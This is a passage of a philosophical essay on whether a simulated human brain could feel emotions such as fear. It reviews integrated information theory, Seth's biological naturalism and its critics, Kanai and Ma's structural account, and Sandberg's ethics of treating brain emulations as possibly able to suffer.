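In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a big enough grid of very simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He took this as a refutation of integrated information theory. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and said that our intuitions about such things aren't reliable. Functionalists make the same reply to the nation of China thought experiment, so neither side can easily reject it when the other uses it.

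Another objection concerns evidence. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that a one-way network has no integrated information but can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. Whatever a conscious system does, some unconscious system could do too. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into the "unfolding argument". Scientists test theories of consciousness largely by what people do and say. If a system with plenty of integration and one with none could do and say exactly the same things, no such test could show that integration matters to consciousness.

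This is a serious problem, but other theories share it. Anyone who thinks that a giant table of stored answers would feel nothing, however it behaved, also believes that internal workings matter. A defender can say that we should test the theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extend it to machines. The extension is the weak part, because people differ from conventional computers in many ways besides their causal structure. Success in predicting when patients are awake or asleep would therefore be modest evidence about a simulated woman.

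Critics also object to the theory's mathematics, because an earlier version could give dozens of different values for the same simple circuit. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, the theory also implies that inactive parts of a system can affect its consciousness. If one of the woman's neurons stayed silent the whole time she looked at the snake, disabling it beforehand could still change what she felt, even though every other neuron would fire exactly as before. Some people find this less plausible than the idea that software could feel fear.

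None of this shows that the theory is false, but a team shouldn't conclude from the theory that their copy feels nothing. The four-gate example shows what follows if the theory is true, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

### Consciousness and life

Seth thinks that integrated information theory may be wrong, but that conventional computers may still be the wrong kind of thing to have feelings. He defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains that this is a different kind of requirement from integrated information theory's, because the properties that matter in that theory aren't particularly biological.

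Seth's case rests partly on doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of. Engineers design computers so that the same program runs on different machines, but brains evolved under no pressure to allow this. For example, nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by passing straight through their membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it almost everywhere. Some of the firing that modellers copy may also help maintain the neuron itself, by protecting it from a build-up of harmful chemicals.

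He also borrows an argument about energy from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Software can outlive the machine it runs on only because computers constantly correct small errors, which uses a lot of power. Brains use very little, so they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be "mortal", meaning they can't be separated from the tissue that carries them out.

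These points count mainly against premise 2, that a full copy preserves the brain's functions. A modeller could add nitric oxide and harmful chemicals to the interaction rules, but each addition would strengthen Mandelbaum's worry about how much a simulation would require. Seth accepts that a computer can simulate such processes, but says the results may be only approximate and the computations would differ.

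His positive argument goes further, and would apply even to a very accurate copy:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its mistakes. Emotions are part of how it predicts and controls the body's condition to keep the body alive.
2. This self-maintenance goes all the way down. Every cell is constantly rebuilding itself, so there is no level at which the living material is just a medium for running something else.
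3. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and nor does a program rebuild the computer it runs on.
4. So a simulated brain probably lacks what makes our feelings possible.

Seth connects the first two steps through the "free energy principle", a mathematical proposal that cells and brains stay in existence by keeping a quantity related to surprise low. He doesn't claim to have proved the conclusion. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based.

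Seth's argument plausibly explains why fear feels bad and why it is so concerned with the body, but its support for the conclusion that feeling needs living material is weaker. Lungs are made of cells that constantly maintain themselves, yet a non-living machine can oxygenate the blood during heart surgery. So something can depend on life in every animal that has it and still be possible without life. Seth could reply that feeling, unlike oxygenating blood, is not a function. That may be right, but then the fact that emotions help keep us alive can't by itself show that feeling needs living material.

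### Replies to Seth

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, one of several published commentaries on Seth's article, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees that consciousness is probably biological but rejects the role Seth gives to prediction. He points out that a male funnel-web spider can spend years in its den catching whatever walks past, but has to leave and take risks to mate. If the spider's aim were to avoid surprises, it should stay in the den. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was good, so releasing them at the right moment can't be a way of making their later sensations more predictable.

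Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action, not the other way round. This seems true of fear as well. The woman jumps back because the snake might bite her, and the jump would protect her just as well if it led to many surprises. If Godfrey-Smith is right, Seth needs another link between the self-maintenance of cells and the feelings of a whole animal.

Godfrey-Smith doubts premise 2 of the copying argument but accepts something close to premise 3. According to course notes from Sorbonne Université, he denied in a March 2026 article that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in whether they were conscious.

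Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses could appear in machines fairly soon. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build chips that work in continuous time, and are interested in mortal computation because it saves power. If one of these properties is what makes a system conscious, a suitably designed machine will be conscious, living or not. If Seth's followers instead choose a property that machines still lack, they will have to choose another whenever engineers reproduce it.

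Kleiner suggests avoiding this problem by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. This would mean that the woman's copy isn't conscious, because the team can't write a program without a formal description. But the claim describes only what consciousness isn't, and it would be very hard to test.

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, the material matters because it makes a psychological difference. In the second, two systems could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, but only the living one would be conscious. He objects that the second version leaves consciousness with no important psychological role. The woman's feeling of terror, for example, would add nothing to how she runs, remembers or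 warns her neighbours. Some philosophers accept that, but it fits poorly with an argument that begins by explaining what feelings do for an organism.

*Diverse Intelligence* argues that anyone is unlikely to draw a convincing line around the materials that could be conscious, because biologists and engineers are producing hybrids of evolved and designed parts. But some cases could be clear even if the line is blurred, and a program on an ordinary computer may be a clear case of something that couldn't be conscious.

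### The right structure in the machine itself

The arguments so far disagree about what a simulation would need to feel emotions. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to make the question precise without assuming that a simulation would feel anything. They accept that many simulations wouldn't. A film of the woman's brain activity would feel nothing, and neither would a rock whose states somebody had matched to her brain states with an elaborate code. In both cases, the pattern exists only in an observer's interpretation.

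They ask instead whether a machine *realises* the brain's structure. This means that the machine's own physical states respond to one another, to inputs and to interference as the brain's states do. Their illustration has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which can be 0 or 1:

*x(t+1) = y(t)*

*y(t+1) = x(t) XOR input(t)*

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is the value of *x*. If both parts start at 0 and a single 1 arrives as input, the two parts pass it back and forth, and the output keeps switching between 0 and 1 long after the input has stopped.

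A long row of gates, with a new pair for every moment, could produce the same outputs as the loop, and so could a lookup table. The three systems would be indistinguishable from outside for as long as the row lasted, but a researcher could tell them apart by interfering with their parts. To hold *y* at 0 in the loop, she holds one component, and the switching stops. In the row, she would have to hold a separate gate for every moment, and in the table there may be no *y* to hold.

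Kanai and Ma therefore deny that matching behaviour is enough. But they would accept an ordinary program that kept *x* and *y* in two memory registers, because changing a register has the right effects on everything that follows. Here they disagree with integrated information theory, which holds that what matters is how the underlying gates affect one another.

They have two objections to doing that. First, treating each hardware element as a unit is a choice made from outside. The units that matter might be combinations of elements, such as all the circuits that together store a simulated neuron's voltage. Second, integrated information theory has an exclusion rule that allows consciousness at only one scale. If a system could be conscious at more than one, the copy might feel fear at the scale of simulated neurons whatever was true of the transistors. Tononi could reply that a simulated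 neuron acts only through the processor and so has no causal power of its own. But the woman's neurons also act only through their molecules, so he needs a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. The exclusion rule would provide one, if true.

Defenders of the copying argument reply that Seth has to say what living material contributes. If metabolism matters, it is part of the structure that the copy must reproduce. The same applies to the body and surroundings. If fear depends on a racing heart and a snake that can bite, copying the brain alone would not be enough, and the simulation must also include the body, the world and their interactions with the brain. Simulated water can't wet the computer, but it can float a simulated leaf and dissolve simulated salt. Similarly, the copy's simulated surroundings must affect her as real ones would. The copying argument already needed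 amending to include the body, and this amendment is more demanding.

Kanai and Ma prove that if feelings depend only on the brain's structure, any machine that realises that structure has the same feelings. They say the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. They don't argue that feelings do depend only on structure, or that any present computer would realise the brain's structure. Their mathematics covers only systems that move through a finite number of states in fixed steps with no randomness, and they have no rule for choosing the right scale.

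They do show that "it's only a simulation" isn't an argument until critics say what the simulation is missing. The critics' answers have different consequences for the team's choice of hardware.

| What a feeling might need | On a conventional computer | With a physical circuit for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's unspecified causal powers (Searle) | Missing, unless the computer happens to have them | Unknown |
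| Integrated physical causes and effects (Tononi and Koch) | Almost entirely missing | Could be present |
| Living, self-maintaining material (Seth) | Missing | Still missing, unless the circuits also maintain themselves |
| The right structure in the machine's own states (Kanai and Ma) | Could be present | Could be present |

### Treating the copy as able to suffer

The team may have to decide what they can do to the copy long before anyone settles which row is right. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who wrote the Oxford roadmap with Bostrom, proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He thought it was better to treat an unfeeling emulation kindly than to be cruel to one that feels.

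*Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of his article, lists questions this raises, including how to give emulations a good quality of life, when it is acceptable to end or restart one, and what happens if researchers end one version while others are still running. For the woman's copy, the rule would require the team to have a good reason before releasing the snake, and not to set her bodily inputs to zero just to see what happened.

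The rule is appealing because it is often easy to follow. If a test doesn't need her to be frightened, the team can block the fear or leave out the snake, and they lose little if it turns out that she couldn't feel anything.

But wrongly treating software as conscious also has risks. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, warns that people may form one-sided relationships with systems that express emotions but feel nothing, and that others could exploit this. Seth worries that if we credit machines with minds too easily, we will come to think less of our own. These objections are stronger against believing that the copy suffers than against Sandberg's rule, which requires only caution.

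A stronger objection is that assuming an emulation suffers as a living animal does can lead to more suffering, if researchers then use living animals, which certainly feel. Suppose they can test a painful drug on 20 living mice or on 1,000 runs of an emulated mouse, and think there is a 1 percent chance that an emulated mouse suffers as a living one does. The expected suffering is that of 20 mice if they use the living animals and 10 if they use the emulation, so they should use the emulation. If they count every run as a suffering mouse, they will compare 20 with 1,000 and use the living mice.

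Sandberg could answer that his rule is meant to make people look after emulations, not to settle every choice between an emulation and an animal. He could also question the 1 percent chance, because nobody can yet estimate it precisely enough to rule out 3 percent. At 3 percent, the emulated mice would have the greater expected suffering.
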